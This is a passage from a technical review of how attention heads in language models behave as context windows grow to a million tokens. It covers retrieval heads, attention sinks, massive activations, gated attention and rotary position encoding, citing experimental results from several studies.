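Nearly every retrieval head survived context extension, but in the models with the narrowest heads, three of the seven retrieval heads found afterward were new. A list of retrieval heads made before extension would therefore still be mostly accurate, but for those models it would miss almost half of them. The counts are small, and Tokui and colleagues had to sharpen the original models' attention at run time to make the comparison. They also cite work by Liang and colleagues, who found that retrieval scores rose during long-text training while the top heads stayed largely the same.

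### A test at a million tokens

Testing whether a list of heads is complete requires leaving the listed heads intact and restricting the others, rather than masking the listed ones. *DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) did this by cutting the other heads off from most of the input.

Their aim was to save memory. Storing the keys and values for a million tokens takes at least 137 gigabytes in Llama-3-8B, more than one GPU can hold. If most heads only use the first few tokens and the most recent ones, the model can discard everything in between for those heads. To find out which heads these are, Xiao and colleagues gave each head a gate α between 0 and 1 (in models where several heads share keys and values, the group shares a gate). The gate mixes two versions of the head's output:

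output = α × (attention to all tokens) + (1 − α) × (attention to the first and recent tokens only)

Every gate starts at 1. The model reads a long text containing ten random passkeys of 32 words each, then has to recite them. Training runs for 2,000 steps and adjusts only the gates. It penalises both the sum of the gates and any change in the model's final-layer vectors during the recitation, so a gate stays high only if lowering it would change those vectors. Xiao and colleagues then rank the heads by their gates and give full attention to as many as the memory budget allows.

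This definition of a retrieval head is broader than the copying score because it covers any head that needs access to the middle of the input, whatever the head does with it. It also accounts for what the head's values contribute to the output. When Xiao and colleagues chose heads by their attention patterns instead, the compressed model retrieved passkeys much less accurately.

They tested the method on a version of Llama-3-8B with a window of 1,048,000 tokens. They searched for retrieval heads on inputs of at most 32,000 tokens, then gave half of the model's heads full attention and ran needle tests at lengths up to the full window. The model found the needle at all depths, about as well as it did with full attention in every head. While the model wrote its answer, the other half of the heads could attend only to the first 64 tokens and the latest 256, or 0.03% of the longest input.

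This is the only study of retrieval heads described here that reaches a million tokens. It shows that heads found at 32,000 tokens are enough for a needle test on an input 33 times longer.

Half the heads is far more than the 3% to 6% that pass the copying score, though. Some heads in that half might do nothing useful at 32,000 tokens but become essential at a million, and the test would not reveal them. The million-token result also comes from only one model and one easy task. On LongBench, a set of more realistic but much shorter tasks, the same model averaged 40.2 with full attention on half its heads and 40.1 with full attention on all of them. Keeping full attention on only a quarter of the heads in a version of Llama-2-7B lowered its average from 37.5 to 34.5. The paper's figure of 3.3 million tokens is how much text fits in one GPU's memory when Xiao and colleagues also store the numbers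 less precisely. They did not measure accuracy at that length.

### Is there a fixed set of heads?

An average score can make a group of heads look more stable than it is. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the copying test to one output token at a time, with a random string of letters and digits as the needle. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 heads copied at a typical step, but which heads did so kept changing. Over the whole experiment, 238 of the model's 1,024 heads copied at least once.

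One study compared the heads active at each token with a fixed list of the 20 heads that copy most on average. It measured overlap as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Across five models, this overlap ranged from 0.18 to 0.46. The overlap between the heads active at one token and those active at the next ranged from 0.28 to 0.51.

These numbers look worse for a fixed list than they are. If 13 heads are active and all 13 are on a list of 20, the overlap is 13/20, or 0.65, so even perfect agreement scores well below 1. Llama 3.1 8B's actual overlap was 0.35, which works out at eight or nine of the 13 active heads being on the list. Lin and colleagues also tried a list of 100 heads. The overlap dropped further, and they concluded that the active heads don't come from a slightly larger fixed pool. But a longer list lowers the highest possible overlap too:

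| Model | Active heads per token | Overlap with top 100 | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.97 | 0.124 | 0.130 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.69 | 0.096 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.18 | 0.180 | 0.202 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.20 | 0.061 | 0.062 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.13 | 0.061 | 0.061 |

The last column shows what the overlap would be if every active head were on the list. The measured values are close to it, so nearly all the active heads in four of the models belong to a fixed top 100, as do about nine in ten in Qwen3-8B. The active heads change from token to token, but mostly within a pool of about a tenth of the model's heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, a list of 20 heads misses about a third of those active on any given token.

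Lin and colleagues also masked heads token by token. They ran the model once to see which heads copied, masked those heads, and made the model choose the token again. Retrieval failed almost completely in Llama 3.1 8B, while masking the same average number of heads from the top of the fixed list did much less harm. In a follow-up at 5,000 tokens, masking up to 20 of the currently active heads reduced accuracy from 100% to zero, even though several heads from the fixed list started copying in their place.

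This result partly follows from the procedure. The researchers picked heads they had just seen copy the right token, and the model had to reproduce the whole random string, so a single wrong character counted as failure. Still, the experiment shows that the other heads can't fully replace the active ones. Lin and colleagues don't break down the counts of active heads by length, so it is unclear whether the turnover gets faster as the input grows.

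### Heads that the copying score misses

A head can help a model find a passage without copying any of it. If a contract lets either party leave after 30 days and a user asks how to cancel, the answer may share few words with the clause. A head that helps the model find the clause would then score close to zero for copying.

In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) score heads by the total attention from the question's tokens to the passages that answer it, so the model doesn't have to write anything. They call the top-scoring heads QRHeads. With only 70 questions about long chat histories, they were able to find these heads in Llama-3.1-8B.

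Only 8 of the top 32 QRHeads are also among the top 32 heads by copying score. The lists are still related, since two random sets of 32 from 1,024 heads would share one head on average. Masking the 32 QRHeads made the model fail needle tests almost completely, while masking the top 32 copying heads had far less effect. This counts somewhat against the copying score, because it was built on needle tests, whereas Zhang and colleagues found their heads on a different task.

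Logit-contribution scoring instead measures how much the vector a head adds to the residual stream, taken alone, raises the logit of the right token. A head with 60% of its attention on the first token of the prompt and 30% on the right word in the needle scores zero for copying, but it may well be raising that word's logit, which its logit contribution would show. The contribution also shrinks as the head's attention to the needle weakens, so this score is better suited to comparing prompts of different lengths. However, it misses heads that act through other heads, such as one that marks a passage for a later head to copy.

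No study described in this section ranks one model's heads at a short length and again at a much greater one, then counts how many stay near the top. Zhang and colleagues come closest. They picked QRHeads in Llama-3.1-8B on inputs of 32,000 tokens and again on inputs of 128,000, then used each set to find relevant passages in 128,000-token inputs. On chat histories, the heads picked on shorter inputs found 85.2% of the relevant passages, those picked on longer inputs found 85.6%, and all the model's heads together found 78.2%. On a search task, the first two sets differed more, scoring 63.9 and 67.2.

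Heads picked at 32,000 tokens still perform well at 128,000, though they are sometimes not quite the best available. This doesn't show whether the same heads rank highest at both lengths, because two lists can perform equally well and still contain different heads. When Zhang and colleagues picked heads three times from separate samples of questions, any two of the top-64 lists for Llama-3.1-8B shared 51 to 53 heads. Lists picked at different lengths would therefore have to share clearly fewer than 51 before anyone could conclude that the heads had changed.

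### Finding the passage but attending to it too weakly

Liu's measurements in the previous section linked wrong answers to lower attention on the evidence, but Liu didn't test whether raising that attention would correct the answers. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DySCO*.

The first task requires several lookups in a row. The input lists the links of a network, and the model has to trace a path from one node to another. Every node on the path has exactly one outgoing link, so at each step the model only has to find the right line in the list. Qwen3-8B chose the right link more than 90% of the time on short lists, but about 20% of the time at 32,000 tokens.

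At most steps, even at 32,000 tokens, the right link was still among the 5% of links that the QRHeads attended to most. But the attention it received had fallen sharply, roughly in line with accuracy. The softmax would produce this pattern if the ranking held while attention was spread more thinly. The top 5% is an easy standard to meet on a long list, though. In a list of 2,000 links it includes 100, so the heads may have kept the right link near the top without ranking it first.

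Ye and colleagues then used the heads' ranking to adjust the model's attention as it generated text, without changing its parameters. Before each new token, their method, DySCO, runs part of the model to see where 16 QRHeads are attending. It selects the input tokens that together hold at least 95% of that attention, up to 8,192 tokens. It then runs the whole model, adding a constant to the selected tokens' attention scores in every head, which multiplies their weight relative to the other tokens. A factor of 3, for example, would raise a selected passage's share of attention from 2% to about 6%.

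The method raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on complete paths at 16,000 tokens from 19% to 33%. Selecting the tokens with 16 random heads gave 20%, so the choice of heads matters. Selecting the tokens once at the start and keeping them throughout gave 23%, presumably because each step needs a different link. The method also raised Qwen3-8B's score at 128,000 tokens on LongBench v2, a set of realistic long-text questions, by 6.7 points.

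This is good causal evidence that weak attention accounts for some of the failures on long inputs, and that heads chosen in advance still attend to the right places at 128,000 tokens. But weak attention doesn't account for all of the failures. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on complete paths rose only from 1% to 2%, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 21% to 33%, well below the 80% it reached at 4,000 tokens without the intervention.

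### What training experiments add

If the heads that copy from short inputs also copy from long ones, strengthening them on short inputs should help with long ones. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, tested this with a method called RetMask. They identified retrieval heads using needle tests of up to 5,000 tokens, then masked those heads in a copy of the model. Both versions answered ordinary chat requests. They then used a standard training procedure to teach the original model to prefer its own answers to those of the masked copy.

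The requests averaged 64 tokens, yet Llama-3.1-8B improved on HELMET, a collection of long-text tasks, at every length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. At 128,000, its average score rose from 46.4 to 48.7. When Ma and Okazaki made the damaged copy by masking the same number of other heads, the average rose only to 47.2, so roughly two thirds of the gain came from targeting the retrieval heads. The largest relative improvements were in citing sources (from 3.1 to 5.3) and ranking passages by relevance (13.7 to 18.2). Summarisation gained the most points, but it gained slightly more when the damaged copy had other heads masked. The retrieval scores of the targeted heads also rose, by 0.05 on average, while those of the other heads hardly changed.

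The gain at 8,000 tokens was about the same size as the gain at 128,000. This is consistent with the same heads mattering at both lengths, although better retrieval heads would also help if other parts of the model were the main problem at 128,000. Other models benefited less. Qwen3-8B gained 0.9 points at 128,000 tokens, slightly less than it gained when random heads were masked instead. Ma and Okazaki attribute this to Qwen3 spreading retrieval over more heads, so the unmasked heads can compensate and masking doesn't damage the copy enough. A list of heads from a short test is probably less useful for such a model.

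Tokui and colleagues trained models whose attention layers had the same total size but were divided into either many narrow heads or a few wide ones. They tested models with 3 billion parameters on RULER, a set of needle tests and related tasks, at lengths from 4,000 to 256,000 tokens. The average score was 48.3 with heads of width 128 and 58.5 with heads of width 512. The two designs differed by less than a point on ordinary short-text tests, so short prompts would not have revealed the wider heads' large advantage at retrieval.

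All three designs had similar numbers of retrieval heads. The wide-head models have fewer heads overall, so retrieval heads made up about a quarter of the heads that can attend to the whole input in the small wide-head model, compared with 7% in the narrow one. Wu and colleagues' figure of 3% to 6% therefore describes the models of its time, not models in general. Widening only the queries and keys helped more than widening only the values, which suggests that narrow heads have trouble distinguishing the right position from the others.

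To test what changes during extension, Tokui and colleagues froze all the weights that produce queries, keys, values and head outputs, then trained the rest of the small models on sequences of 262,144 tokens. The wide-head model gained 7.4 points over the original, and the narrow-head model gained nothing. Unfreezing the attention weights added only about 2 points in each design. Most of the wide-head model's improvement therefore came from parts outside the heads, such as the MLPs and the vectors that represent words, which change what the heads receive. So even if the same heads copy before and after extension, the rest of the mechanism may have changed. A researcher who explains the original model's retrieval only in terms of its heads could miss most of what extension improved.

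### Finding a passage without using it

A model can also find a passage and fail to act on it. Du and colleagues saw a version of this when Llama-3.1-8B recited problems it could no longer solve. *MWE-ECL* (He, Villavicencio and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same gap in larger models, in one case at a million tokens.

He and colleagues test models with phrases that have a literal and a figurative meaning. In one test, the input opens with a description of a warehouse that stores sacks of beans. Neutral filler follows, then a final sentence in which Riley "spilled the beans" during the closing shift. The model has to choose whether Riley revealed a secret or dropped actual beans. A separate question checks whether the model can identify which of two scenes the text described. The researchers call this check retrieval, but picking one of two options is easier than repeating a passage.

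DeepSeek V4 Flash identified the scene every time at both 512,000 and a million tokens. It interpreted the phrase correctly 86% of the time at 512,000 and 88% at a million. With the scene removed, it was right about half the time, so the scene influenced most of its answers. When it failed, it gave the phrase its usual meaning despite the scene.

Across eight models and inputs with up to 128,000 tokens of filler, He et al. found 19 misreadings of "cold feet". Each time, the model chose the figurative meaning when the scene called for the literal one, though it had identified the literal scene correctly when asked directly. One possible explanation is that the direct question leads the model to attend to the scene again, while otherwise it can answer from the familiar phrase without looking anything up. The study measured only the models' choices, so it can't show whether the retrieval heads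 attended to the scene when the models got it wrong.

It's also unclear how much of this is due to length. DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy at interpretation was already below 90% with 2,000 tokens of filler, and was 88% with 128,000. V4 Flash's accuracy fell from 94% at 128,000 tokens to 86% and 88% at the two longest settings, but He and colleagues ran those tests under a different configuration and caution against reading the results as a trend.

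Three of the eight models, Qwen3.6-Plus, GLM-4.7 and GLM-5.1, made no mistakes on either question in English. They were also the only three that ran with their providers' default reasoning settings. He and colleagues switched extended reasoning off for the other five, all of which interpreted the phrases less accurately than they identified the scenes. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that reasoning removes the difference in accuracy, but that is the obvious thing to test next. Running V4 Flash at a million tokens with reasoning switched on would show whether the model can use the scene when it can write down what it found first.

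## Attention sinks

When a retrieval head has nothing to copy, its largest weight usually falls on the first token of the prompt. Many other heads do the same for most of a text, even if the first token only marks the start of the text. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, called such tokens attention sinks. In Llama-2-7B, they found that the 4,096th token of a text often gave more than half of its attention to the first token, except in the two lowest layers.

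The first token shares a softmax with every other token, so its attention weight should shrink as the input grows. If heads depend on that token, they may behave differently at a million tokens in a way that short prompts would not reveal.

### Why the first token

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe. Most tokens don't follow an apostrophe, so the head usually has nothing useful to add, but its attention weights must still sum to one. If it attended equally to every token so far, it would add the average of their values to the residual stream, which would be noise to the later layers.

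An attention head can do almost nothing by giving most of its weight to the start marker, whose value vector is the shortest in the text. Suppose that vector has length 0.05 and all the others have length 1. With 95% of the weight on the marker, the head's output has length at most 0.05 × 0.95 + 1 × 0.05, or about 0.1. Other tokens with short value vectors could serve the same purpose, but the first token is the only one that every token can attend to.

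The first token's high attention score comes from the direction of its key. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that this key is unusually short in Llama-3-8B but points in nearly the same direction as the queries of other tokens. In effect, this adds a constant amount to the first position's score.

If the first token's lead in attention score stays constant, its share of the attention shrinks as the input grows, as the right key's share did in the earlier worked example. Veličković and colleagues' limit on any token's weight also applies to the first token. Unless its lead grows, a head that does nothing on a short prompt will add an average of the whole text on a very long one.

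### Massive activations

To act as an attention sink, the first token must have much the same key in every prompt, even though prompts start with different words. Standard models produce this key with massive activations, which are coordinates of the residual stream with values far larger than the rest. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found some that were 100,000 times larger than other activations. In Llama-2-7B, they occur in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and their values hardly depend on the input.

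A different Sun leads the team that worked out how these values produce a sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trace the process through Llama and Qwen models:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention layer applies the same fixed linear operation to it in every prompt. This turns its vector towards a particular direction.
2. One or two early MLPs respond strongly to that direction. In a few coordinates, their output grows with the square of the vector's component along it, which produces the massive activations.
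3. The large values stay in the residual stream, because the layers that follow add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the end of the model, other layers add values of the opposite sign and cancel them.
4. Before each attention layer, the model rescales every token's vector to a standard length. If two of 4,096 coordinates are 1,000 and the rest are about 1, rescaling leaves the two at about 45 and shrinks the rest to about 0.05. Almost everything specific to the word disappears.
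5. A head therefore computes nearly the same key for the first token in every prompt, and training can align the head's queries with it.

In seven models, more than 98% of vocabulary tokens produced massive activations when placed first. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, narrow the trigger further, to a single coordinate in the input of the MLP that produces these activations. The coordinate's position is fixed for a given model.

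The sink does not always form at the first token. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that Mistral-7B has its massive activations at the first full stop unless the prompt opens with a start marker. Gu and colleagues found that the sink disappears from Mistral and Llama models when the input is one token repeated throughout, because every position then has the same vector and the same massive activations. Researchers who lengthen prompts by repeating a token should check whether they are also changing the sink.

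A model can also have sinks without massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and changed where the model rescales its vectors. In one variant, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 92, but the share of heads with a sink fell only from 46% to 42%. Sinks and massive activations usually occur together in standard models, but measuring one is not a substitute for measuring the other.

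### What happens without the first tokens

While trying to save memory, Xiao and colleagues discovered how much models depend on sinks. A chatbot that runs all day accumulates keys and values, and the obvious way to limit them is to keep only the most recent ones. They tried this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens and measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between (lower is better).

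| Tokens kept in memory | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Latest 1,024 | 5,158 |
| First 4 and latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

The model failed once its first tokens were removed, and keeping four of them restored its performance. Replacing those four with line breaks worked almost as well, so their content hardly mattered.

The breakdown occurs because the softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to one. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the first token and 10% to everything else. Without the first token, the same scores give every other token ten times its former weight. A head that was adding almost nothing now adds its full output, and this happens in many heads at once. Some models were less affected, such as Falcon-7B, whose perplexity was 17.9 without the first tokens and 12.1 with one of them.

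Xiao and colleagues turned this fix into a method called StreamingLLM, which keeps the first four tokens and a sliding window of recent ones. It numbers tokens by their place in memory, so position numbers never exceed the range used in training. Perplexity stayed steady over 4 million tokens of books.

Although the text was 4 million tokens long, the models could attend to only 1,024 or 2,048 tokens at each step, because the method had deleted the rest. The deletion hardly affects perplexity, since the last page or two is usually enough to predict the next word, but it does affect accuracy on questions about earlier text. With 2,048 tokens in memory, a version of Llama-2-7B answered 85.8% of questions correctly when the answer was 460 tokens back, 75.3% at 1,840 tokens and 0% at 2,300. With 16,384 tokens in memory, accuracy was 28.5% at 13,800 tokens and 0% at 18,400. Xiao and colleagues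 say that the method doesn't extend the context window.

DuoAttention, described in the previous section, restricts half of a model's heads in the same way but lets the other half attend to everything, so the model could still find a needle among a million tokens. In the restricted heads, this also limits how much the sink's share of attention is diluted, because only a few hundred other tokens are included in the softmax.

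### Rival accounts of what sinks do

Barbero and colleagues' apostrophe head suggests that a sink lets a head do nothing. If so, a head with a rare trigger needs a sink at every input length. To keep the head inactive, the sink's attention score has to exceed the other tokens' scores by a margin that grows with the logarithm of the input length. This explanation also predicts that sinks will disappear if heads get another way to output nothing.

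Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks protect against over-mixing. Each attention layer adds a blend of other tokens' information to a token's vector, and after many layers the vectors can become hard to tell apart. Longer inputs and deeper models should make this worse, so larger models and models trained on longer texts should develop stronger sinks.

The evidence fits both predictions, that sinks increase with training sequence length and with model size. Among models of about 120 million parameters trained on the same amount of text, those trained on 128-token sequences developed essentially no sinks, and those trained on longer sequences developed more, up to a plateau. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the first token at least 80% of their attention rose from 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model to 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model. But larger models may also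 have more specialised heads with rarer triggers, which would produce the same rise without any over-mixing.

They tested the mechanism more directly in Gemma 7B by changing one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best". The change affected other tokens' vectors much more when they removed the start marker. But removing the marker can severely damage a model's performance. In one of their own small models, trained with the marker always in first place, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The change may therefore have spread further in Gemma because removing the marker damaged the model.

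Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Spectrum*, object that sinks replace one kind of sameness with another, because every token copies from the same place. This seems less of a problem when the first token's value vector is close to zero, because each token then mostly keeps what was already in its residual stream.

Gu and colleagues instead treat sinks as, at least in part, a by-product of training with a softmax. In their small models, sinks appeared after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps and were weaker at low learning rates. A stronger penalty on large model weights raised the share of heads with a sink from 15% to 41%, though even stronger penalties damaged the model. When they replaced the softmax with a function whose attention weights need not sum to one, no sinks formed in models of up to a billion parameters. If this is right, a sink's strength depends on how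 developers trained the model, and a longer input affects it only by diluting it.

These accounts are partly compatible, since a head that does nothing also doesn't mix information between tokens. None of them implies that attention always needs a fixed sink. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025) studied models that attend in both directions and generate text by filling in a fully masked sequence over many steps. Sinks in these models often moved during generation, and masking them did little harm.

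### Training only on distant positions

In the experiment most directly relevant to length, Sun and colleagues trained language models on predictions from only a limited range of positions in a text. Models normally learn from their predictions at every position, including the early ones, where they have little to attend to. A model trained on positions 1,024 to 4,096 still read the earlier tokens but didn't learn from its predictions there.

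| Positions that counted in training | Heads with a sink | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1% | 5,411 | 12.4 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 46.3% | 4,442 | 10.6 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 8.0% | 42,365 | 10.1 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 7,193 | 10.6 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 5.8% | 30,634 | 10.0 |

As long as early positions counted, the maximum length made little difference. When they didn't count, most of the sinks vanished, although the massive activations grew and perplexity hardly changed. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks help heads make local predictions by letting them attend to a few nearby tokens and give the rest of their weight to the first token instead of distant text.

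This result undermines Barbero and colleagues' over-mixing explanation. Models that learn only from distant positions always have thousands of tokens to mix, so they should need sinks most, yet they have the fewest. The result is still compatible with Barbero and colleagues' measurements, because sinks could increase between 128 and 256 tokens and then level off.

It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a head needs a sink when it has nothing to do, because an apostrophe head has no more to do at position 3,000 than at position 30. Long inputs may give heads another way to do nothing. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 10 unrelated values of length 1, the random part of their average has a length of about 0.32. Over 3,000 values it is about 0.02, so the average is almost the same at every token and the rest of the model can learn to subtract it. If this is right, a sink that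 weakens over a million tokens may do less harm than the arithmetic suggests, as long as the model has had enough training at that length. A good test would be to check whether heads in the long-range models spread their attention this evenly.

The ablation mostly suggests that sinks will persist in models with million-token windows, because developers usually train on short texts first and even a long text contains early positions. However, those positions make up a tiny part of the training signal in long texts. The first 1,024 are 25% of a 4,096-token sequence but 0.1% of a million-token one. Sun and colleagues trained every model from scratch on sequences of at most 6,144 tokens, so their results don't show whether training on long texts weakens existing sinks.

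### Gated attention

If a sink is a way for a head to do nothing, an explicit off switch should make it unnecessary. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added one. After a head has computed its weighted sum of values, the model multiplies each entry of the result by a gate between 0 and 1:

gated output = head output × σ(*xW*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*))

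Here *x* is the current token's rescaled residual-stream vector, and training sets the weights *W*. When the gate is near zero, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream, whichever tokens it attends to.

In models with 15 billion parameters, the gate cut the average attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the average of each layer's largest activation from 1,053 to 94. The gates averaged 0.116, so they were nearly closed most of the time. When Qiu and colleagues used a gate that couldn't go below 0.5, 45.1% of attention still went to the first token. Sun and colleagues got a similar result in their own models. A gate that responded to the current token cut the share of heads with a sink from 46% to 4.5%, while a gate with the same setting for every input left it at 42.2%. These results are the strongest evidence for the do-nothing account, because they show that being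 able to switch a head off when it isn't needed removes the sink.

Qiu and colleagues then tested longer inputs, using models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. They trained these models further on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then extended the context window to 128,000 with YaRN, which rescales the position encoding. They scored the models on RULER, the set of needle tests and related tasks mentioned earlier.

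| Input length | Standard, before stretching | Gated, before stretching | Standard, after stretching | Gated, after stretching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 88.9 | 90.6 | 82.9 | 88.1 |
| 32,000 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 37.9 | 72.9 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 37.5 | 66.6 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 31.7 | 58.8 |

The gap at 128,000 tokens is large, but most of the damage came from the change to the position encoding, so the gap doesn't show that sinks ruin long-context performance. The two models were equal at 32,000 tokens before stretching, which then lowered the standard model's score at that length by 41.6 points. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a model with sinks can't readjust them to the new encoding without more training. That is plausible, but the gate also made the models slightly better at predicting ordinary text, so its advantage may not come entirely from removing the sink.

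Removing sinks also doesn't guarantee good results on long inputs. Tao and colleagues tested several designs on NoLiMa, a needle test in which the question shares few words with the needle. At eight times the training length, their own design scored 83%, about 50 points higher than gated attention.

### Sinks at a million tokens

Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) point out that published sink measurements stop at 128,000 tokens, while reports on models with longer windows give test scores without showing where the attention goes. Even 128,000 overstates the range of the evidence. Qiu and colleagues' RULER scores reach that length, but their 46.7% and 4.8% figures come from models trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens. StreamingLLM processed 4 million tokens but kept at most 2,048 in memory at a time.

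*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reports experiments only on four models of about a million parameters, trained on artificial sequences of 96 tokens and tested on up to 768. One of its tables lists its longest context as a million tokens, but for that length the paper only describes a plan to measure the released Kimi K3 model at seven lengths from 4,000 tokens up and judge the results against thresholds fixed in advance.

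The small models support the view that sinks depend on what training rewards. When Rizwan and colleagues trained a standard model to predict every token as well as answer a final question, it gave the first token an average of 31.6% of its attention. When they trained it only on the answer, the figure was 4.9%, and the model answered about as well. Both versions did poorly at the task, scoring about 33%, where naming any value in the input at random would score 25%. The three runs trained on every token gave 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%, so comparisons between designs mean little at this scale. The gate made no clear difference, but training had hardly closed it, and its average value was 0.686.

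Rizwan and colleagues' results show how easily a change in length can mislead. As the length grew from 96 to 768 tokens, the first token's share of attention fell from 31.6% to 12.6%, which looks like a weakening sink. But that share rose from about 30 to 97 times an even split, and they conclude that the sink is getting worse. An attention head that didn't change would produce both trends. If the first token's score is always 5 higher than the other tokens' scores, and those are all equal, its share falls from 61% to 16% over the same lengths, while the ratio to an even split rises from 59 to 125.

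The same problem affects the standard count of heads with a sink. Gu and colleagues count a head if the first token gets more than 30% of its attention on average, and by this measure 99% of the heads in Llama-3-8B have a sink. They also found that such counts tend to fall on longer inputs, and recommend comparing models at a fixed length, such as 64 tokens. A lower count at a million tokens could therefore reflect only a larger softmax denominator. Measuring the first token's lead in raw attention scores at both lengths would show whether the heads themselves behave differently.

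## Rotary position encoding and its extension to longer inputs

A raw attention score depends on both the content of two tokens and the distance between them. Most current models encode this distance with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Su and colleagues introduced in 2021. RoPE turns distances into angles, so an input much longer than the training texts can produce angles that did not occur in training. Developers therefore change the encoding when they extend a context window, which changes the scores in every head that uses RoPE.

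### How rotation encodes distance

RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. A query with 128 coordinates has 64 such arrows. Before computing the attention score, the model turns each arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position.

Take one pair that turns by θ radians per token (a full turn is 2π, or about 6.28 radians). The query's arrow has length |*q*| and direction α, and its token is at position *m*. The key's arrow has length |*k*| and direction β, and its token is at position *n*. After rotation, the arrows point in directions α + *m*θ and β + *n*θ. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, so this pair adds

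|*q*| |*k*| cos(α − β + (*m* − *n*)θ)

to the score. The positions appear only as the difference *m* − *n*. If both tokens move 5,000 places along, nothing changes. The whole score is the sum of 64 such terms, up to a constant factor.

A head can use this to attend one token back. If its queries and keys make α − β equal to −θ whatever the words are, the cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at a distance of one token. A single pair isn't enough, though. With θ = 1, the cosine drops to 0.54 at a distance of two tokens but is back up to 0.96 at seven, where the angle is six radians, nearly a full turn. Pairs that turn at other speeds have to cancel these false peaks.

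The speeds fall steadily from the first pair to the last. For pair *i*, counting from 0, in a head with *d* coordinates,

θ_*i* = *b*^(−2*i*/*d*), and one full turn takes λ_*i* = 2π*b*^(2*i*/*d*) tokens.

The number λ_*i* is the pair's wavelength, and *b* is a constant called the base. The original choice was 10,000. With that base and 128 coordinates, the wavelengths run from 6 tokens to about 54,000:

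| Pair | Tokens per full turn | Turns in 4,096 tokens | Turns in 1,048,576 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 652 | 166,886 |
| 32 | 628 | 6.5 | 1,669 |
| 45 | 4,080 | 1.0 | 257 |
| 46 | 4,712 | 0.87 | 223 |
| 63 | 54,410 | 0.08 | 19 |

In a model trained on inputs of 4,096 tokens, 46 of the 64 rotary pairs pass through every angle during training. The other 18 never complete a turn. The slowest pair rotates about 27 degrees over a training input, but makes 19 full turns over a million-token input.

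RoPE encodes relative distance, but *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the slow pairs also encode absolute position. In training, every distance from the first token has its own angle in those pairs, and the model can learn to rely on that. This may explain why models fail on inputs longer than their training texts. The failure is abrupt. In *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model with a billion parameters trained on 4,096-token texts scored 39.7 on RULER at that length and 0.01 at twice the length.

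### Position interpolation, NTK-aware scaling and YaRN

Let *s* be the new length divided by the old one. Going from 4,096 tokens to 1,048,576 gives *s* = 256.

Position interpolation, which Chen and colleagues and a developer called kaiokendev proposed separately in 2023, divides every position by *s*:

angle at position *m* = (*m*/*s*)θ_*i*

The last token of the million-token input now gets the angles that token 4,096 had in training, so every pair stays within the range it covered in training. But neighbouring tokens become hard to tell apart, because the fastest pair now turns 0.2 degrees per token instead of 57. A head tuned to look one token back would instead look most strongly 256 tokens back, unless further training corrected it. Peng and colleagues report that earlier projects could raise *s* to about 8 before the output got worse, even with fine-tuning (a short round of further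 training).

NTK-aware scaling, which a Reddit user called bloc97 posted that same year, leaves the positions alone and raises the base:

*b*′ = *b* × *s*^(*d*/(*d*−2))

NTK stands for neural tangent kernel, a theory of how networks learn, which suggested that removing the fast rotations would do harm. For *s* = 256, the base rises from 10,000 to about 2.8 million. The fastest pair keeps its speed, the slowest turns exactly 256 times more slowly, and pair 32 turns about 17 times more slowly. This preserves position information for nearby tokens, but some pairs between the fastest and slowest now reach angles they did not reach in training. Pair 46 covered 0.87 of a turn in training and would cover 3.9 turns in the million-token input.

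YaRN avoids this by sorting the pairs according to the number of turns they complete in training, *r_i* = *L*/λ_*i*, where *L* is the original length:

θ_*i*′ = (1 − γ)θ_*i*/*s* + γθ_*i*

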